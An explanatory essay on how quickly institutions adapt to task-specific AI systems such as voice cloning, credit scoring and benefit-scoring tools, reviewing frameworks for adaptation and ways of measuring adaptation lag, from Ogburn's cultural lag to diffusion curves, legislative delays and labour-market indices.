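# How fast society adapts to task-specific AI, and whether such systems create new kinds of risk

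## Task-specific AI, adaptation and lag: the terms of the question

A task-specific AI system, also called narrow AI, is an automated system built or sold to do one job, such as trading shares, scoring loan applicants or copying a voice. Institutions arrange their work around assumptions about what is hard to do. A system that makes one hard thing easy can make one of those assumptions false while leaving everything else unchanged, and the institution then needs time to adapt. People disagree about how long this takes, what goes wrong in the meantime, and whether the problems differ in kind from those caused by earlier technologies.

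Voice checks at banks are a small example. Many banks once used the tagline "Your voice is your password", according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. The check relied on callers being unable to produce somebody else's voice on demand. Synthetic voices remove that safeguard without affecting the bank's ledgers or staff. By early 2023 a reporter had passed Lloyds Bank's voice check with a synthetic copy of his own voice, which prompted a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), *Fooling a Voice Authentication System with an AI-Generated Voice*. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint, PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

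A commenter on Schneier's post asked what was new about this, given that a reporter had also fooled a door lock with a rubber cast of his own fingerprint. If there is a difference, it is probably that voice software takes less effort and works remotely. It needs only a recording and a telephone line, while the cast requires a finger and a visit to the door.

### What counts as task-specific

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. This division works well when every product has its own model, but less well now that one firm can build a customer-service chatbot on another firm's general-purpose system, as the report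 describes. The chatbot handles complaints, but the model underneath could also write computer code. If products are classified by their underlying model, the chatbot does not count as task-specific, even though it affects the complaints department in exactly the same way as a purpose-built system would.

The same assessment counts image generators as general-purpose, along with models such as AlphaFold 3 that predict the structure of biological molecules. It includes the latter because a model trained on protein structure is also useful for predicting how proteins interact or for designing certain peptides. This is reasonable in a study of models, but a study of institutions is better served by classifying systems by use, because institutions have to cope with what a system is used for, whatever else it could do.

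A chess engine is task-specific on either definition. A credit score is a less obvious case, since the formula behind it may be decades old and few people would call it AI. It still qualifies by use, because it is automated, its maker sells it to do one job, and lenders rely on the result. If a landlord starts using the same score to choose tenants, it makes sense to treat that as a separate use, because the safeguards on lending do not cover renting.

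The third test is a photo-editing app that runs on a general image model. Only the app is task-specific. The boundary is awkward, because a person who types the same request into a general chatbot may get the same picture without using a task-specific system. That awkwardness seems worth accepting, because packaging the model as an app lets people do the job without skill at writing instructions and creates a seller whom a regulator can find. The regulator's power is still limited, since taking the app off the market leaves the model in place for the next seller.

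### Diffusion and adaptation

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use, as distinct from its invention. A technology can take years to come into common use after it first works, and most of its effects on institutions depend on that use.

Adaptation means changes in rules, practices or defences that reduce the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread. The definition follows *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which borrows from climate policy the distinction between adapting to a problem and dealing with its source. Cutting emissions deals with the source of climate change, whereas a sea wall reduces the damage from the change that still occurs. The AI counterpart of cutting emissions is what the paper calls a capability-modifying intervention, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting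 who may use it.

Their argument for adaptation begins with the falling cost of training. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As the price falls, the number of developers a government would have to supervise grows, until supervision becomes both impractical and unwelcome. Small teams with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can also often remove its safeguards cheaply. Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that can't answer questions about virology is of little help to a medical student.

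Bernardi and colleagues write about advanced AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human abilities, and remark that efforts to deal with more modest systems already consist largely of adaptation. If anything, their cost argument looks stronger for task-specific systems. Many of these never needed an expensive model, so governments may never have been able to control them by watching a handful of developers.

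They set out a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability; it becomes available to users (they call this step "diffusion", a narrower sense than regular use); somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm; an initial harm follows; and that harm leads to a wider impact. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to particular people, to steal sensitive files from an arms manufacturer. Adaptation can act at three points in this chain.

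- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- **Defence** accepts that the messages will arrive and reduces the chance that they succeed. The company can train staff to recognise them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** accepts that the thief gets in and limits the consequences. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that the stolen collection is worth less to a buyer.

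This scheme counts punishment as avoidance, although it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters. In the bank example, avoidance would include prosecuting people who impersonate customers, defence would be a second check besides the voice, and remedy would be refunding the customer whose account the caller emptied. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which an analyst could map onto the chain in several equally valid ways, so the boundaries between the categories are partly a matter of choice. They do not claim that the measures they list would work, and their framework is for finding options, not ranking them.

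Adaptation also requires people to act repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, identifies and assesses possible responses, implements some of them, and measures whether they worked, then starts again. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going resilience. A delay at any step can hold up the rest. Harm from AI is often indirect, which slows recognition, and sometimes somebody has to invent the right response, as with airbags in cars. Societies can also be slow to act on a known risk, as they were with smoking, where action took decades after people widely understood the harm.

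Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, to mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying delay because it focuses on who has to act and what stops them. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI risks, so the existence of a measure is weak evidence that a society has adapted.

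### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the most hopeful account of how much warning a society gets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, when defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

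The idea depends on the claim that the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, even though the price of building the best model in the world keeps rising. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the most advanced systems can therefore concentrate on a few very large projects, while one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

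Toner concludes that trying to keep such abilities out of circulation indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective, and that governments should use the buffer to strengthen defences. They can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability before it arrives and by delaying its wide release. She does not promise that this will be enough, because a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much more dangerous, or the necessary repairs might be too slow.

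Task-specific systems raise two further difficulties. First, the buffer exists only if a capability starts out expensive and available to few people. If a small developer publishes a cheap tool on the day it first works, there is no buffer. Even a deliberate restriction can be brief. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Second, the argument concerns outsiders who misuse a tool. When a public authority buys a system to score benefit claimants, the harm can start with the first official user, whether or not criminals could also obtain the system. The useful warning period is then the one before the purchase.

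### Lag, pace and control

The buffer is the time a society has to adapt. The adaptation lag is the interval between a change that calls for adaptation and an adaptation that works. A figure for the lag is meaningful only if its start and end dates are given.

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed that the parts of a culture change at different speeds. Tools, machines and other material things tend to change first, and the customs, laws and institutions adjusted to them change later, a delay he called cultural lag. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes the later changes as inventions too, "social inventions" made in response to technical ones. Ogburn's reasons for the delay were often mundane, such as the fact that most American state legislatures of his day met only every two years. A more serious reason was that frequently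 only one group, such as workers injured by machines, needed a reform that everybody had to decide on.

Ogburn tried to measure lags, and his treatment of American forests shows how hard that is. He dated the start of a real conservation policy to 1904 at the earliest, judged that the country should have begun in roughly the 1870s, and so arrived at a lag of at least a quarter of a century. The later date is more or less a matter of record, but the earlier one depends on a judgement about what good policy would have been. Critics attacked the concept of lag for this subjectivity. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception, attributes the concept's long survival to the way it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. The criticism is a good one, but it applies less to a lag measured from an event, such as a working demonstration, than to one measured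 from a date when somebody ought to have acted.

Writers on law and technology make a narrower claim, known as the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Some activities then fall under obsolete rules, or under none. The related Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people could easily change a technology early on, when they do not know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, they have built too much around it to change it easily. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted air pollution from traffic. Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology gathers constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

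Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. This seems to conflate two different problems. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have solved the pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known how to regulate exhaust fumes. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI policy today the "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people unprotected.

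Collingridge proposed ways round his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and rarely engage with the rest of his argument. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can reverse, and choosing systems whose performance does not collapse after a mistake. A bank can switch off a voice check without rebuilding its other systems, so a task-specific system seems to do well by these standards, though the bank would then need another way to identify callers. Shearman (2026), in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, a short briefing produced with a student-led cybersecurity group, still described voice authentication as widely deployed in finance and public services, three years after the Lloyds test.

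### The four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare delays across very different systems:

- **Capability date:** the system can do the job.
- **First-harm date:** the first documented harm occurs.
- **First-rule date:** the first binding rule aimed at the system or its use takes effect.
- **Effective-control date:** evidence shows that the harm is contained. This date may not have come.

These dates need not fall in this order. For voice copying, the capability date is early 2023 at the latest. The Lloyds test does not give a first-harm date, because the reporter broke into his own account. A bank that stops using voice checks may contain this fraud among its own customers before any legislature acts. A rule that banks ignore would give a first-rule date without containing the fraud.

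## How adaptation lags are measured

Adaptation lag has no standard measure. Researchers have counted the years between events, fitted curves to the spread of machines, timed how long bills take to pass through Congress and tracked changes in the mix of jobs. Their figures range from about 400 days to more than 60 years, largely because they use different events to mark the start and end of the lag.

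### Intervals between dated events

The oldest method is to subtract the date of a technological change from the date society adapted to it. Ogburn tried this on American forests, but he worked out his theory of cultural lag most fully on industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and it was tolerable to make injured workers prove their employer's negligence in court. Factories and railways made injuries common, while courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, been careless, or been hurt through a coworker's fault. Workers' compensation laws eventually replaced the lawsuit with an almost automatic payment.

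As with the forests, the end date is easier to find than the start date. Apart from a few narrow schemes, no American state had a compensation law in force before 1910. Twenty-two states had one by 1915, and forty had one by 1920. Ogburn put the end date at about 1915.

Nobody had counted industrial accidents in the mid-nineteenth century, so Ogburn had to estimate when the lag began. He took the 1913 death rate among industrial workers, roughly one per thousand after some adjustment, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths that year. Using the ratios of deaths to injuries from 1917, he added about 100,000 injuries that disabled a worker for four weeks or more and 350,000 shorter ones. He thought these numbers justified a compensation law even if the true rate was only half as high, and he placed the start of the lag between 1850 and 1870.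 He put the lag at about half a century, although his dates imply a range of 45 to 65 years.

Other start dates are possible, and several of them rest on firmer records than his.

| Start of the clock | Lag to 1915 |
|---|---|
| 1841: first American case on the fellow-employee defence | 74 years |
| 1850: Ogburn's earliest date | 65 years |
| 1870: Ogburn's latest date | 45 years |
| 1885: Alabama passes the first state law weakening the employers' defences | 30 years |
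| 1908: Congress passes a compensation law for federal employees | 7 years |

The court case and the statutes have exact dates, but none of those dates marks when the country needed a compensation law. The exercise still has some value, because the lag is less than a decade only if one counts from 1908, when the adaptation was already under way. All the earlier starting dates give a lag of decades.

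Measuring the lag as a single interval also counts everything before the end date as failure. By 1910 several states had weakened the employers' defences, which helped a small number of workers. In New York, which had passed such a law, insurers still paid on only about one in eight reported injuries. Adaptation is better described as partial and poor for decades, then quickly improving, which the half-century figure doesn't show.

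### Diffusion curves

Economists have measured a related quantity, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Records often begin long after the technology arrived, so *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) infers the arrival date from the shape of the later adoption curve.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a country that has just adopted a technology uses only a few versions of it, so each new version adds a lot. Later versions add less, and growth slows. The slowing part of the curve follows ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. Its slope is 1/(t − T), or 0.1 ten years after adoption and 0.02 after fifty. If two countries' curves in 1920 differ only in that one is still bending sharply, that country probably adopted later. Comin and Hobijn used American data to estimate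 the features that all countries should share, allowed for each country's income, and then found the value of T that best fitted what remained of each curve.

For example, the estimated adoption years for merchant ships with steam or motor engines are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The 1959 date means that the growth of the Nigerian fleet looks like that of a country that adopted in 1959, though people in Nigeria may have seen steamships earlier.

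Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the mean lag was 47 years and the median 35. Railways and steam and motor ships took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives a mean of 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extends the method to 31 technologies and gives a mean of 41. These averages include only the country and technology pairs for which the method gave usable answers, about two-thirds of them in the 2008 version. For most of the rest, it implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

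The most important finding here is that adoption has sped up. A technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Some of this acceleration may be an artefact of the data ending in 2003, because a technology invented in the 1980s could not show a lag of 50 years, even if some countries would take that long to adopt it. This is less of a problem for nineteenth-century technologies, which had time to show long lags, so the acceleration is probably real, but its recent pace is less certain.

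A tool can also reach every country quickly but remain little used in most of them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from level of use by treating each country's adoption curve as a common curve that late arrival shifts sideways and light use shifts downwards.

Neither shift measures adaptation in the sense used here. A country that adopted the car in 1900 and seat belts seventy years later would still have a short adoption lag for cars. The diffusion figures can be used to estimate how much time institutions have to adapt. If technologies now arrive in years rather than decades, institutions that adapt at their old speed will be exposed to the risks for longer.

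### Days from proposal to enactment

Legislative delay is convenient to measure because parliaments keep dated records. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI. They were mainly interested in which risks and industries the documents cover, but they note that several measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, giving examples of 664, 445 and 435 days.

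The three delays average 515 days, but that average means very little because Hung and colleagues chose the measures as illustrations. The slowest measure concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, the second sets up AI training for government purchasing officials, and the third deals with systems and processes for countering human trafficking. None is an obvious case of a legislature urgently trying to contain a harmful machine. Hung and colleagues contrast such delays with the gap of less than 100 days between two versions of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But a well-drafted law on automated lending, for example, would not expire when a developer released a new version, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks.

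Measuring the lag from a bill's introduction to its enactment leaves out the years before anyone introduced a bill. It also leaves out bills that failed. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of 43 American and European legislative documents on labelling AI-generated content, found that only seven had become law. Most of the failed bills lapsed when the legislative session ended. A study of only the seven that passed might make legislatures seem faster than they are.

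A count of new AI laws also excludes older laws applied to AI. Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT about four months after its launch, using privacy rules that were already in force. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about finance and health care, which receive little coverage in AI-specific documents but are heavily regulated in general.

Even for a single law, the measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) measures legislative lag as the time from the launch of ChatGPT to 1 August 2024, when the European Union's AI Act entered into force, which is about 610 days. But most of the Act only applied from 2 August 2026, which makes the lag 3.7 years. An amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk uses, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, to 2 December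 2027, which makes the lag for those duties just over five years. The start date is also questionable, since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lenders were scoring borrowers by computer long before either. For most task-specific systems, the launch of a chatbot is the wrong start date.

### Reporting, response and adjustment

A more promising approach is to divide the delay into parts. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, does this for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. The proposal has four components:

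- **Reporting latency** is the time before the deployment of a system, and its effects on people's work, become reliably visible to the authorities.
- **Institutional response time** runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- **Distributional adjustment time** runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.
- **Coverage** is the share of deployments that the reporting includes.

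The most useful part of the measure is its definition of a substantive response. A response ends the lag if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. It seems right, for example, that a minister's speech about a new technology does not end the lag.

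Measuring coverage helps identify institutions that respond quickly to the systems they know about but miss many others. Suppose a labour inspectorate responds within three months to every warehouse robot it knows about, but firms report only one robot in five. The inspectorate would have an excellent response time even though 80% of the robots had received no response.

Liu sketches how this might work in a warehouse company that introduces mobile robots. The company would report the robots' operating hours and its workers' hours on each type of task. A review would start if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu says these thresholds are illustrative and that nobody has validated them. The framework as a whole is also illustrative and unvalidated, and it has produced no measured lags. Its three intervals can overlap,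 so they shouldn't be added together. For example, wages may start to fall before the authorities have verified anything.

The measured institutional lag ends when a formal review opens, but the review might conclude that nothing needs doing, or reach the right conclusion and be ignored. Researchers would still need to measure whether the harm fell.

### Resilience indicators

Researchers can also assess how well equipped a country is to respond, rather than timing past responses. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from disaster planning to do this. It groups indicators under vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely or worse), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies and investments that reduce the risk over the longer term).

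For cyberattacks, a country's dependence on digital services would indicate vulnerability, how quickly organisations patch their software would indicate coping capacity, and the supply of future security specialists would indicate adaptive capacity. Some of the proposed indicators are indirect. For example, the number of people in a country with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, might stand in for the number of security professionals.

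Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia but did not attempt a total score. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no scores for other countries, so it was hard to judge whether Australia was doing well. Many of the available data were rankings, which show whether one country is ahead of another but not whether either is safe. Up-to-date information was also often hard to find.

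These indicators describe one point in time, so they do not measure a lag. Repeating them every few years might show whether a country's preparations were improving. They are most useful for hazards that have not yet caused a disaster, where there is no completed interval to measure. Their weakness is that many of them record only that a plan exists, and the plan may never be used.

### Changes in the mix of jobs

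Employment data offer a measure that does not depend on anybody passing a law. The dissimilarity index summarises how far the mix of occupations has changed between two dates:

D = ½ × Σ |change in each occupation's share of employment|

The vertical bars mean ignoring the sign of each change, and Σ means adding up the changes over all occupations. Suppose an economy has three occupations, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and some years later the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. The changes are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, which sum to 10. D is half of that, or 5 points, because the sum counts each shift twice, once as a loss for one occupation and once as a gain for another. D is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

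*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale University, uses this index to compare changes in the American occupational mix since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with changes during the periods when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the internet period, with a difference of about one percentage point, and part of the shift began in 2021, before ChatGPT was available. On this evidence, the first three years of generative AI look like ordinary technological disruption.

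More recent evidence on young workers is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in the August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title nevertheless begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the two findings are compatible. An index for the whole economy is poor at detecting trouble in a small group. If these young workers made up 1% of all employment, for instance, a 19% shortfall among them would move the index by about a fifth of a point. The gap alone does not establish that AI is the cause, since exposed jobs may differ from others in other ways, such as their sensitivity to interest rates.

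By the same arithmetic, if an occupation with 0.05% of the workforce disappeared, D would rise by only 0.05 points, too little to notice. This is a serious limitation for studying task-specific systems, which are likely to affect one occupation at a time. The index also misses changes within a job. In Liu's warehouse, robots take over the carrying while people continue to pick and pack, so every worker keeps the same occupation in the statistics even though the work, its pace and perhaps its pay have changed.

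The share of American firms that say they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. That is a quick rise, though most firms still don't report any use. The measure counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot to draft letters the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI.

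These data mostly reflect general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They provide a background rate of change for the economy but cannot show whether pricing software or a benefit-scoring system has overwhelmed the institution around it.

### The productivity J-curve

Slow adaptation inside firms may show up in productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology requires firms to invest in things that national accounts mostly do not record, such as new procedures and retrained staff. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, producing a J-shaped curve.

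Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around a new system, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable that the accounts leave out. When they return to production and the redesigned firm makes 115 units, productivity appears to jump, partly because the accounts never counted the redesign as an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

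A dip in productivity after firms adopt a technology may thus mean that they have not finished reorganising. It could also mean that the technology does not work, so the dip is informative only alongside evidence that firms are investing in new ways of working. The J-curve also describes only how long firms take to benefit. A bank could finish reorganising and reach record productivity while its customers were still losing money to scams that use copied voices.

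### Common errors

Many adaptation lags have not ended, and leaving out these "right-censored" lags, as statisticians call them, makes adaptation look faster than it is. For example, if societies contained three hazards after two, three and four years, and two others are still uncontrolled after ten, the completed lags average three years. Including the unfinished ones at their current length raises the average to 5.8 years, which is still too low because both are growing. The median is four years however long the last two take. If fewer than half the lags have ended, the median is also unknown, and researchers can report only a minimum. Voice copying has a capability date of early 2023 at the latest and no effective-control date, so its lag in October 2026 is at least three and a half years.

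Choosing only cases that went wrong pushes the estimate the other way. Scandals leave inquiries, court records and dated newspaper stories, but a bank that quietly dropped its voice check before anyone robbed a customer leaves almost no record. Researchers can use a collection of scandals to study how institutions fail, and sometimes why, but they need a comparable list of systems that caused no trouble to estimate how often institutions fail or how long the typical lag is.

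Passing a law also does not guarantee a working control. Ogburn ended his measurement of the lag when the industrial states had passed compensation laws, but he acknowledged that many of these laws were optional for employers, paid too little, and in most cases reached perhaps no more than 75% of employees. He also looked for an effect on accidents. In a group of iron and steel plants, their frequency fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, and their severity by about a quarter. Dating effective control requires this kind of evidence, although these figures cover only one industry, and employers had other reasons to prevent accidents, such as keeping good workers.

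### Is delay worth its cost?

Some writers on technology policy think that a long lag is often a virtue rather than a fault. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that is unsure about a new factory can build now or keep the right to build later, and that right has a value that the firm loses once it builds. Likewise, a regulator that waits keeps the ability to write a better rule once it knows where the problems are. On this view, people who want law to catch up with technology overlook the value of keeping that option.

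Suppose a new system has an even chance of being harmful, and a harmful system will do 200 units of damage if nobody regulates it. A rule would cost 60 units, prevent all later damage, and be very hard to repeal. Regulating now costs 60 for certain, while never regulating costs 100 on average. Suppose also that after a year everyone will know whether the system is harmful, and that a harmful system would do 10 units of damage in that time. Waiting a year and regulating only if necessary costs 70 if the system is harmful and nothing if it isn't, an average of 35, so waiting is the best policy.

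Dickinson also argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early rules harm competition and are hard to repeal. Established companies help to write them, smaller competitors struggle to comply, and agencies find their own procedures so burdensome that they leave outdated rules in place. He gives the example of Bluesky, a small network that withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He adds that waiting for new statutes does not leave people unprotected, because general law already covers fraud, injury and broken contracts, whatever device is involved. In response to critics who say the risks are too high to wait, Rinehart similarly points to consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 existing federal documents relevant to AI.

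These are good arguments, but they depend on conditions that do not always hold. If the harmful system did 100 units of damage in the first year instead of 10, the average loss from waiting would be 80, and regulating at once would be better. The two policies break even at 60 units of first-year damage. Waiting also has to produce knowledge. If nobody collected any information during the year, the regulator would face the same even odds at the end of it, after a year of possible harm. Liu's reporting latency matters here because a government that waits has to be able to observe what happens in the meantime. The case for waiting therefore seems to support early rules on disclosure, even where it counts against early rules on conduct.

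Collingridge's dilemma adds a further difficulty, because the option to regulate may lose value as people come to depend on a technology. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* tries to quantify the effect of delay with a simulation based on the dates of the EU's AI Act. Starting a year earlier reduced the modelled burden on society by 64%, whereas halving the two-year roll-out reduced it by only 30%. This supports early action less than it appears to, because starting a year earlier brings forward the midpoint of institutional change in the model by a full year, while the shorter roll-out brings it forward by only six months. The two policies therefore achieve much the same reduction for each month gained. More importantly, the simulation leaves out the possibility that an early rule is a worse rule, which is Rinehart's whole argument.

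The history of workers' compensation is probably better evidence. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France followed in the 1890s. American legislators could have studied several working examples by 1900, but most took more than another decade to act. Ogburn roughly estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men in the United States between 1870 and 1910. Injured workers and their families suffered most of the harm from the legislatures' choice to wait.

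## How to tell a new kind of risk from ordinary disruption

A slow response to a risk is not evidence that the risk is new. American workers waited decades for compensation laws, even though people already understood factory injuries and a fairly simple kind of statute eventually dealt with them. Anyone who thinks a task-specific system has created a new kind of risk needs an account of ordinary disruption to compare it with.

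*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known account of AI as ordinary disruption. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through the same slow stages as earlier technologies. They still expect major effects, and put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that invention, application and adoption run at different speeds, and that institutions and safety requirements slow adoption, so the effects arrive slowly enough for ordinary governance to handle.

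### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from its development into a product, a person or firm's decision to use that product, and the wider social process by which use grows. In the programming example from Narayanan's talk slides, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation is the eventual adaptation.

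Speed at the first stage does not guarantee speed at the others. Electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades. Cars can't learn through a million crashes the way a chess program can learn through a million lost practice games, which harm no one.

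One objection is that software reaches its users at once, whereas people had to build, ship and wire up every electric motor. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. AI models spread cheaply after release, and safety incidents can spread worldwide in hours. *Lab vs. Life*, a premise-by-premise critique of the essay, also raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, so firms would not need to reorganise around it.

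In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deploying a technology is not the same as people adopting it. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI lacks the waiting period that came with the internet in the 1990s, when people often waited for computer prices to fall and practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. But they think this change has made adoption only slightly faster.

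Their own example suggests that adoption can sometimes be much faster. When GPT-5 began to choose the model type automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically because users no longer had to change their habits. Low average use also limits harm less than it limits benefits. Productivity depends on many people using a tool well, but if the tool is useful for fraud, 1% of 200 million users is two million people, enough to do a lot of harm.

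Task-specific systems also have fewer steps left that could delay their adoption. A seller has already turned the method into a product for a known job, so the buyer doesn't need to work out what it is for.

### Institutions as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim that institutions limit adoption with their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests included information that would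 be missing when a doctor had not yet recognised the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the applications on this list have proliferated, so caution has slowed the adoption of sophisticated methods but not the practice of scoring people by computer. A simple formula that wrongly flags a family can do as much damage as an advanced one. The slow spread of modern machine learning is therefore weak evidence that task-specific systems spread slowly.

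Misuse is a more direct problem for this premise, because a fraudster can use a system without approval from a purchasing department, safety regulator or malpractice insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main defences should be downstream of the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, but mail filters and browser protections can still stop the fraud. This is a good answer where such defences work, but it is less helpful where the system has defeated the defence itself, as happened with voice checks at banks.

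Competition might also weaken the restraints on adoption. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that firms willing to disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws, could out-compete cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. The cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But crashes are visible and fairly easy to trace to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because the harms of recommendation algorithms are hard to attribute, competition pushed companies to use them more heavily, and regulators were slow.

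### Is there time to govern?

Social media is also a problem for the conclusion that slow adoption gives governments time to respond, because a government cannot use that time until somebody has traced the harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow regulation is a problem even at the present speed of adoption, and that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks.

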